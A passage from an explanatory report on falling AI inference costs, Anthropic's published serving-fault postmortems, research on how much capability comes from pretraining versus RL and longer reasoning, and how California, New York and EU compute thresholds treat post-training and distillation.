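| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2046 | 2121 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 38.5 | 40.1 |

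According to The Decoder, DeepSeek attributed the small differences mostly to shorter answers on hard reasoning problems and found that the differences disappeared when the two models used similar numbers of tokens. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than its predecessor on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long inputs, where sparse attention might be expected to do the most harm. DeepSeek kept V3.1-Terminus available for about two weeks so that customers could compare the two models.

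This change involved training as well as serving. DeepSeek had to train the indexer to imitate the old model's full attention, and the mid-training for V3.2-Exp used 946 billion tokens in total.

That would take about 170,000 GPU-hours at the rate of V3's original pretraining, or about 890,000 at the rate of its context extension, which also used long inputs. At DeepSeek's usual $2 an hour, the cost would be $340,000 or $1.8 million. With a saving of $2 per million tokens, DeepSeek would recover that cost after serving 170 billion to 890 billion tokens at the full 128,000-token length.

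### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro

Developers can also use more computation for each answer and sell that setting under another name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run in a setting that uses parallel computation while answering. Such systems generally make several attempts at once and then select or combine them, but the card doesn't explain OpenAI's procedure.

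How much this helps depends on how well the system chooses among the attempts. If a single attempt has a 60% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, a majority vote among five is right at least 68% of the time. A perfect checker would find a correct answer among the five 99% of the time.

OpenAI mostly treated its safety results for GPT-5.5 as a good guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, but it tested the Pro setting separately where it thought the extra computation could materially change the risk. A developer may therefore need to evaluate two products even when they use the same weights.

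### Tools, prompts and memory

An agent completes a task through a series of requests to the model, and the harness sets the contents of each one. In OpenAI's example, a coding agent responds to one instruction by inspecting source code, searching past deployments, reading incident reports, editing a file and running tests. If this takes 30 requests, a one-second delay per request adds half a minute.

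Reusing the cache between requests saves much more. Suppose the first request contains 20,000 tokens and each of the next 29 repeats the previous request and adds 2,000. The 30 requests contain 1.47 million input tokens in total, but only 78,000 of them are new. At V3.2-Exp's prices, the input would cost 41 cents without the cache and 6 cents with it.

The server can reuse the cache only up to the first token that differs from the previous request. OpenAI's harness therefore adds new material only at the end of the conversation and always lists tools in the same order. It also limits a tool's output to 10,000 tokens by default and shows the descriptions of many tools only when the model needs them. Both measures save money and leave out text that could distract the model.

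A harness can also change how well a model performs. In July 2026, Latent Space reported two results for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The model scored 7.8% with ARC Prize's standard harness. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with two features of its developer service, one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and one that condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

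The gap overstates the effect of the harness, because the lower score came from a semi-private set of puzzles and the higher one from the public set, which may be easier. But the weights were the same, and keeping earlier reasoning should matter a lot in a long game where the player learns by trial and error.

Latent Space also mentions a study of agents that stored their memories as files. This could halve the cost of finding information in a large store, but it didn't improve the final answers.

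### Anthropic's serving faults

Faulty serving software can make a product worse. Anthropic has published two accounts of periods when users complained that Claude had deteriorated. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026. Neither account traced the problem to new training.

| Began | What changed | What users noticed | Fix or reversal |
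|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Aug 2025 | Some short requests went to servers set up for million-token inputs | Worse answers | From 4 Sep |
| 25 Aug 2025 | A faulty setting on some servers | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code | 2 Sep |
| 25–26 Aug 2025 | New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug | Worse answers | 4–12 Sep |
| 4 Mar 2026 | Claude Code's default effort went from high to medium | The model seemed less intelligent | 7 Apr |
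| 26 Mar 2026 | A bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | 10 Apr |
| 16 Apr 2026 | A new instruction told the model to write less | Worse code | 20 Apr |

The first fault initially affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misdirected. A conversation that reached the wrong server tended to return to it, so some users had persistent trouble while others had none.

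The compiler bug had a longer history. Anthropic's servers calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converted some operations to 32 bits. For example, 0.4010 and 0.4005 are different at 32 bits, but the 16-bit format Anthropic used rounds both to about 0.4004. Parts of the software could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes excluded the token that really was the most probable.

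Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it fixed what it believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. This bug was in a fast approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic's tests had missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores barely moved. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and the three faults it described were all accidents, which is consistent with that statement.

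In March 2026, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. High effort sometimes made Claude Code think for so long that it appeared frozen, and Anthropic's tests suggested that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, but many complained, and the company restored the high default after about five weeks.

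The bug that deleted reasoning had the opposite effect from the ARC-AGI-3 settings. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, so that resuming would cost less. Instead, the software cleared it again on every later turn, and Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Because each deletion altered the conversation, the server could no longer reuse its cache. Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected.

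The instruction to write less told Claude to use at most 25 words between tool calls. It passed several weeks of internal tests. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran broader tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, had already measured a change. InfoQ (2026) describes her audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner, with less research beforehand, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her findings, but it describes closely matching symptoms. The problems affected Claude Code and two related products. Customers who used the same models through the developer service had none of them.

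DeepSeek had a similar fault on a smaller scale. In November 2025, it found that its sample code for running V3.2-Exp arranged some position data wrongly in the indexer, which could make the model perform worse. Anyone who tested with that code may have underestimated the model.

### How cheaper inference helps training

Suppose generating attempts takes 80% of the computing time in an RL run. If inference then needs half as much computing time per attempt, the same total budget covers 1.7 times as many attempts. If it needs a seventh as much, as decoding did for V3.2-Exp at full context length, the budget covers 3.2 times as many. *DeepSeek-V3.2* therefore names inefficient attention as an obstacle to effective post-training as well as to serving customers.

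Customers can spend the same saving on longer reasoning. One cent bought about 6,000 output tokens at V3.1-Terminus's price and buys about 24,000 at V3.2-Exp's, roughly what R1-0528 used on a competition problem. A developer can therefore raise the default reasoning effort at the same cost, which improves the product without changing the weights.

Heavily optimised serving software can also disrupt RL. The software that generates the attempts differs in small details from the software that trains the model, so in a mixture-of-experts model the two may send the same token to different experts (sections of the network). Training then adjusts weights that weren't used in the attempt. DeepSeek solved this by recording which experts the model used during generation and making the training software use the same ones. It has done this since V3-0324 and found it crucial for keeping RL stable.

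Better models can also make inference cheaper, as GPT-5.6 Sol did by working on its own kernels and draft model. OpenAI describes this as a feedback loop, but people directed the process, and the company gave no estimate of how long its engineers would have taken to do the same work.

### How fast costs are falling

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In its example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the average.

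Other estimates vary just as widely. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

Such figures reflect both better serving and other ways of making a given score cheaper, including smaller models. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* argues from price and speed that GPT-4o is probably much smaller than GPT-4, whose output cost $60 per million tokens. The American company Thinking Machines later released Inkling-Small, which is about a quarter of the size of its flagship, Inkling, and came within a point of it on Artificial Analysis's index. Latent Space notes that Luna at its highest effort matched the 51 points of GPT-5.4,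 OpenAI's flagship in March 2026, at about a thirteenth of the price per token. Because Luna is a different model, better serving can explain only part of that price difference.

Profit margins also affect the figures. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* points out that competition stops lowering prices once margins are thin, whereas technical progress can continue. It therefore looks at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to cost because any hosting company can serve them.

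Hardware is also improving. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter more for inference than arithmetic speed.

Nobody has published a breakdown of the 13-fold fall by cause, but the cases here allow a rough guess. If better serving and hardware together make a token from a given model two to four times cheaper to produce each year, smaller models, better training, shorter reasoning and thinner margins would have to account for the remaining factor of 3 to 6.5. Serving would then account for less than half of the fall in most years, and smaller models could easily account for more than serving does.

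Serving also has less room to improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that hardware-specific optimisations always reach a limit. For example, if a developer's chips spend 40% of their time on useful arithmetic, perfect software could make them at most 2.5 times as productive. New chips raise the limit, but engineers then have to repeat much of the work.

Cheaper tokens don't guarantee cheaper tasks. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises a dispute between Ord and Epoch AI. Ord argued that high costs could persist because harder problems need more reasoning, which, unlike training, has to be paid for on every use. Epoch AI disputed his assumptions because the cost of any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Both can be right, since customers tend to move on to harder work. If the price per token falls to a quarter but an agent's tasks grow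 to need ten times as many tokens, each task costs 2.5 times as much.

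## How much of the capability gain comes from each stage

A benchmark score reflects the combined effect of the base model, its post-training, and the reasoning the model does before each answer. Several researchers have tried to estimate how much each of these contributes to rising scores. Their estimates differ widely, mainly because they hold different factors fixed.

### Progress at a fixed pretraining loss

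Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated how fast models improve when their base models don't. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion weights. He measured the loss of each one's base model on text newer than any of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and corrected for differences in how they split text into tokens. Then he fitted a linear equation,

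ECI = a + b × L + c × t,

where L is the base model's loss and t is the release date of the finished model. The coefficient c is the yearly gain among models whose bases have the same loss. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

The fit gives a gain of 6.9 ECI points a year at fixed loss, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models of the reasoning era gained 13.3 points a year, so models with equally good bases improved about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier. Ivanov's interval for that ratio is 35% to 75%. The ratio would be 42% against Epoch AI's own frontier trend of 16.6 points a year.

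The 52% covers all progress at fixed loss, which includes more than post-training's share. Two models with equal base losses can also differ in how long they reason, how closely their developers tuned them to popular benchmarks, and whether they learned from a stronger teacher. Distillation is especially hard to account for, because if the teacher's ability came from a large pretraining run at another company, the gain from that run is counted here as progress at fixed loss.

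The estimate also mostly excludes the gain from adding reasoning, the largest known jump of this kind, because all 19 models already reason at length. Around that transition, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models gained 22 and 10.5 points, respectively, on Anthropic's index in less than a year, with almost no change in loss.

Ivanov got nearly the same result with web text, code and miscellaneous text. At least for open models, this weakens the objection that loss measured on code mainly reflects how much code a model was trained on. Using models from only one developer changed the figure more, though it stayed within the margins of error. He doubts that the result necessarily applies to closed models, which matters for proposals to limit loss.

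The faster progress since April 2024 gives a cruder estimate. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that Epoch AI's index rose by about 8 points a year before then and 15 afterwards. If reasoning and RL caused all of the extra 7 points, they would account for 47% of the later pace. But that assumes pretraining kept contributing 8 points a year, although OpenAI's loss hardly changed in that period. The acceleration was also concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers.

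### Compute-equivalent gain

Another approach converts an improvement into the extra pretraining that would have produced it. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from 2025, did this in three steps:

1. Fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, against their pretraining compute.
2. Find the point on the curve that matches the reasoning model's score.
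3. Divide the compute at that point by the compute of the model without reasoning training.

The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute would produce the same improvement. Suppose models without reasoning training score 50% at 10²⁵ FLOP, 73% at 10²⁶ and 88% at 10²⁷. If reasoning training raises a 10²⁵ FLOP model from 50% to 73%, the gain is tenfold. If it raises the model to 88%, the gain is a hundredfold, because the last 15 points require the same tenfold increase in compute as the first 23.

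Epoch AI found a gain of about ninefold for o1 over GPT-4o on the science test GPQA Diamond. Its estimates across three benchmarks and several pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10 times. The reasoning models probably needed less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts.

The pairs are partly guesses. For example, o3 may be based on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The method also doesn't account for improvements in pretraining between the models used for the curve, so it overstates the benefit of extra compute and understates the gain from reasoning. Very large gains are hypothetical, because there may not be enough text for the pretraining run they imply. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects more broadly that RL can't really be quantified as efficiency. This objection seems most convincing for skills such as operating a computer,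 which a base model might not learn from any realistic amount of text.

A compute-equivalent gain is also specific to the benchmark used to measure it. On roughly a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked, reasoning models did essentially no better than their non-reasoning counterparts. They showed little benefit on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken, or on a test of creative writing.

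Tom Davidson and co-authors used this measure in 2023, before there were reasoning models, to estimate how much developers could gain without expensive retraining, through techniques such as fine-tuning, prompting and tools. Epoch AI judged that reasoning gave about as large a gain as many earlier post-training improvements, but was useful on a wider range of tasks.

### Ord's split between training and longer reasoning

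Epoch AI also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without long reasoning, to Claude 3.6 Sonnet. It attributed the gain about equally to reasoning training and to longer reasoning. For a tenfold gain, an even split means about 3.2-fold from each, because the factors multiply.

That comparison had a flaw, which Epoch AI acknowledged. Even with long reasoning switched off, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the apparent benefit of training came from longer answers. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), corrected for this by comparing the models at equal length. His division is

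total gain = [R(n₀) − B] + [R(n₁) − R(n₀)].

B is the older model's accuracy, and n₀ is the number of tokens it used. R(n) is the reasoning model's accuracy with n tokens, and Ord read it from a line fitted to that model's results. n₁ is the number of tokens in the longest reasoning tested. The first bracket is the accuracy RL adds at n₀ tokens, and the second is the accuracy longer reasoning adds.

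| Benchmark | Added by RL at equal length | Added by longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This is one pair of models from one company, and Ord had to assume that they shared a base. If the newer base was better, RL's contribution would be even smaller, which would strengthen his conclusion. Accuracy can't rise in a straight line to 100%, but he found that using S-shaped curves didn't change the overall result.

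The 92% is the part of the gain that would disappear if customers refused to pay for the extra tokens. That part also depends on training. As Ord stresses, RL taught the newer model to make productive use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. The percentages therefore don't mean that the older model could have gained 45 points on Mock AIME simply by writing more.

Ord went further in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), arguing that extra RL compute brings surprisingly little improvement at a given answer length. Part of his evidence was OpenAI's pair of charts for o1. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recounts that using 100 times as much inference compute raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. RL's line is roughly half as steep, so RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold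 to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

### Replies to Ord

In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that RL gains come largely with longer reasoning, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, and each line is based on a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one small-scale study of RL, an improved recipe gained more than twice as much as GRPO for the same proportional increase in compute. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL in the o1 period, because it was still a small part of training costs.

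Epoch AI's other reply is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability soon falls. Its evidence includes results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort used about 5 million for a similar score. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold, but at that pace it would fall fivefold in a year.

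Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that progress should be attributed to inference scaling only when a model's cost rises as a share of what a person would cost for the same work. Suppose a model does an hour of human work, worth $100, for $3, and its successor does ten hours of the same work for $30. Spending per task has risen tenfold because the task is ten times larger, but the model still costs 3% as much as a person. The post says that most of 2025's progress probably did not come from inference scaling in this sense, though it illustrates the argument with invented data.

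*The Price of Progress* tests how much of the improvement remains when spending stays constant. Its regressions cover models from April 2024 to November 2025 that offered the best available trade-off between price and score. They measure progress in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, so a step from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%.

| Benchmark | Models | Yearly progress | Yearly progress at constant price | Share that remains |
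|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 52% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 81% |
| AIME | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 85% |

A score of 50% on GPQA Diamond would rise to 79% in a year at 1.30 log-odds per year, and to 66% at 0.68. The SWE-bench figures are very uncertain, and the GPQA result depends on which models are included. Among the seven models that set GPQA records, controlling for price made no difference.

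These AIME figures are compatible with Ord's because he held the number of tokens fixed, while *The Price of Progress* holds the number of dollars fixed. Ord attributes 92% of a gain to longer reasoning, and *The Price of Progress* finds that 85% of progress remains at a constant price. When tokens get cheaper, a model can reason for longer at the same price, so gains from longer reasoning can count as progress in the second comparison. A developer who wants to know what training alone achieved would prefer Ord's comparison, while a customer with a fixed budget would prefer the other.

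### Data and model design in pretraining

Improvements in base models can be divided between those that come from data and those that come from the model recipe, meaning the architecture and training settings. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) took a published recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models on combinations from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data or the reverse.

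The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ranged from about 9 billion tokens of text on web pages popular on Reddit to far larger scrapes filtered by trained classifiers. Because the training data varied, comparing losses would have been misleading, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the six years, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two improvements hardly depended on each other, as adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they would therefore have made training about 44 times as efficient, or 1.9 times per year.

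The experiment's main weakness is how little computation it used. DeepSeek V3's pretraining used roughly 300,000 times as much. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many design changes were also meant to make huge runs possible, by keeping training stable or fitting the model into memory, and an experiment with tiny models shows almost none of that benefit. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data, which developers now use widely.

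### Pass@k and the case that RL only selects

Researchers disagree about both the size and the kind of gain that RL produces. Some hold that it makes a model more reliable at things its base could already do, while others hold that it teaches new abilities.

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

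pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves a problem on one try, while pass@k with a large k comes closer to measuring what the model can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions, as a hypothetical set of ten problems shows.

| Model | Chance of success per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% on every problem | 5% | 99.9% |
| After RL | 90% on six problems, zero on four | 54% | 60% |

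Reinforcement learning (RL) can make a model far more useful while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) reported this pattern across several model families, RL methods, and tests of mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when allowed a few attempts at each, but fewer when allowed many. The reasoning that the trained models produced was also already within the range of what their base models would write. Distillation, by contrast, could introduce new reasoning patterns from the teacher model.

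The RL result is plausible because GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 contains a success 1.6% of the time, so training concentrates on problems that the model already solves fairly often.

A large k can make a base model seem to have solved a problem when it only guessed the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

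A theoretical argument supports the same side. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, standard RL can't reach an output to which the base model gives a probability of exactly zero. This rules out very little in practice, because a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. If a proof has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives each a probability of 0.9, it will write that exact proof about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. If RL makes the proof likely, it seems fair to call that a new ability, even though the base model could in principle have written it.

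### Evidence that RL can add abilities

ProRL, a 2025 study of unusually long RL runs, reached a different conclusion from Yue and co-authors. According to the survey *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL argues that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. The survey notes that these gains continued on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems but plateaued on others.

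*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests why the average can hide new abilities. It retested the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts at each stage of RL. A noticeable fraction became solvable, both on problems like those in training and on a separate benchmark. But the model also stopped solving other problems that it used to solve occasionally, and these losses increasingly offset the gains in the overall pass@256 score.

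A problem that a model fails in all 256 attempts may still be within its reach, because a model that succeeds once in 500 tries would score zero about 60% of the time. A further experiment in the study is more persuasive: restricting the RL updates to the hardest group of training problems raised overall pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond its base.

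### Experiments that control pretraining and RL together

Nobody can be sure what an ordinary language model's pretraining data contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all their training data. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems of different difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which excludes lucky guesses.

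On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and co-authors had found. But when the researchers trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, pass@128 rose by up to 42 percentage points, both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20. RL on problems that were too easy or too hard helped much less. Both camps could be right about the tasks they studied, since standard mathematics and coding benchmarks are well covered in pretraining.

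Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the pretraining data included word problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When that setting made up none of the data, or 0.1%, RL could not transfer the model's skills to it. At 1%, RL could, even for problems of 20 operations, although the pretraining examples from that setting had needed only two. RL seems to have combined simple skills into longer solutions, but pretraining had to supply those skills.

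At equal compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. A mix of mostly mid-training worked best for problems just beyond the original range, while mostly RL worked best for problems well beyond it.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran a larger experiment with chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on games between people, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and ran RL on chess puzzles. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL they derived a formula for the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt:

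R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of weights, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the RL compute, and C_ref a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the points added by each tenfold increase in RL compute. A lower loss raised f and more pretraining tokens raised g, so models with longer pretraining both scored higher and learned faster from RL. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-weight language model that the team pretrained mostly on mathematical text.

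The researchers could also see the probability of every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had started below 5% probability, but it also reinforced wrong moves. That helps explain why pass@1 rose steadily while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models. RL also broadened the model's search much more than it deepened it, and lines of play longer than five moves remained difficult.

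These experiments used tiny models on narrow tasks, so their numbers won't transfer to a product like Claude. They still make either extreme hard to defend, because they show that RL can produce solutions the base model would almost never find, but only from skills the base model already has.

### Pachocki's view and the case against it

The chess results give some support to Pachocki's view that post-training mostly harnesses intelligence the base model already has. Pretraining loss predicted the models' scores after heavy RL better than their scores before RL, which may mean that RL brought out differences already present in the base models.

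The small amount of information in RL rewards supports the same conclusion. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit, so R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts could deliver less than a megabyte of information about which answers were correct. V3's pretraining, by comparison, used 14.8 trillion tokens of text. RL of this kind can't have taught the model many facts, but it could still have taught it a great deal about when to use which method, because the right few bits can change behaviour completely.

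The case against Pachocki starts with OpenAI's record. Zvi concludes from the published losses that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Even if the intelligence was already in the base model, it was of little use until RL made it accessible. A measure of intelligence that barely distinguishes GPT-4 from o3 leaves out most of what customers gained over those two years.

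The controlled experiments also give reason to object to the word "harnessing", which suggests that the ability already exists and only needs directing. Zhang and colleagues' models learned through RL to chain 20 operations in a setting where pretraining had shown them only two at a time, so RL had built a new ability from simpler ones. Pachocki has good grounds for saying that post-training depends on the base model, but we can't infer from this where the improvement between two releases came from.

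### Why no single percentage holds

Patel and Han's two factors, data and design, can be separated because they hardly interact. Scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so effects that add on a benchmark multiply when expressed as compute. Each factor's share of the total therefore depends on the units. Expressed as compute, the gain from data was 3.24 times the gain from design, or 76% of the sum of the two. In logarithms, which make the shares add up correctly, data's share was 66%.

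Pretraining and RL interact, so the credit for each also depends on which one a developer improves first. Suppose a weak base model gains 5 points from every tenfold increase in RL, and a strong one gains 8. A tenfold increase in RL is then credited with 5 points if it comes before the improvement to the base model, and 8 if it comes after.

| | Before extra RL | After 100 times as much RL |
|---|---|---|
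| Weak base | 30 | 40 |
| Strong base | 40 | 56 |

A developer that improves both the base model and RL raises its score from 30 to 56, a gain of 26 points. If it replaces the base before increasing RL, the base seems to contribute 10 points, or 38% of the gain. If it increases RL first, the base seems to contribute 16 points, or 62%. The final model is the same in both cases. Averaging the two shares gives 50%, but that is a convention for dividing the gain.

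Removing either stage entirely is not a useful way to measure its share of the capability gain, because so much depends on each one. Without pretraining, RL on language would almost never produce a correct attempt to reward, so all of RL's gains depend on pretraining. Most of a frontier base model's commercial value also depends on post-training, because the base model can't reliably do the work that customers pay for.

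The best division of effort also changes with scale. In the chess experiments, the most efficient share of compute to spend on RL for a model with 20 million weights rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. A developer that has underinvested in one stage will get more from the next dollar spent there than elsewhere. This could be why post-training looked so productive in 2024 and why pretraining looked productive again in 2026.

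The number of releases is an even worse guide to where gains come from, because developers repeat the cheap and quick stages more often, however much those stages contribute. Suppose that in one year a new base model adds 12 points and six later post-training updates add 2 points each. The updates make up six of the seven releases but only half of the 24-point gain. A base model's contribution can also appear late, once the developer has tuned it well, or in a smaller model distilled from it.

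## Laws and proposals that set limits on training runs

The first rules for frontier AI focused on large training runs. Such a run needs thousands of chips for months, so a government has some chance of knowing about it in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends tying regulation to compute partly because only a few companies could carry out frontier runs, and "only once or twice a year". Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such laws are largely based on the assumption that models improve through bigger pretraining. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 supports his warning, because the models became much more capable while probably sharing one base model.

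### The 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

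New York's RAISE Act now uses nearly the same definition. The original version also required that the compute cost more than $100 million, and separately covered models distilled from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law dropped both provisions. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

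Both laws require developers that cross the threshold to disclose and report, but neither caps the size of a training run. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and regularly send the state a summary of any risk assessment of its internal use of frontier models. It must also publish a report, with a summary of its risk assessments, whenever it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

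Both laws therefore count post-training, but whether a release crosses the threshold can depend on which checkpoint the developer starts from. Suppose a base model took 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain and each round of post-training takes 2 × 10²⁵. If each release continues from the one before, the second release reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and becomes a frontier model. If the developer goes back to the base checkpoint every time, each release stays at 9 × 10²⁵ and none crosses the threshold. DeepSeek has used both approaches.

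New York's definition also doesn't specify whether RL compute includes the compute used to generate the model's attempts. Suppose the same base model gets 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL, 80% of it for generating attempts. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP if that 80% counts and 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it doesn't.

Distillation leaves a larger gap, because under the amended law a distilled model is a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, no matter how much ability it gets from its teacher.

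*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of these rules, found that every regime it examined bases its obligations on training compute and none on compute used to answer requests. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists four ways to build a model with frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending unusually large amounts of compute on each answer. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro runs GPT-5.5 with parallel computation, which lets its developer sell extra capability without any training that would count toward a threshold.

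### The EU's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider must then assess and reduce that risk. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

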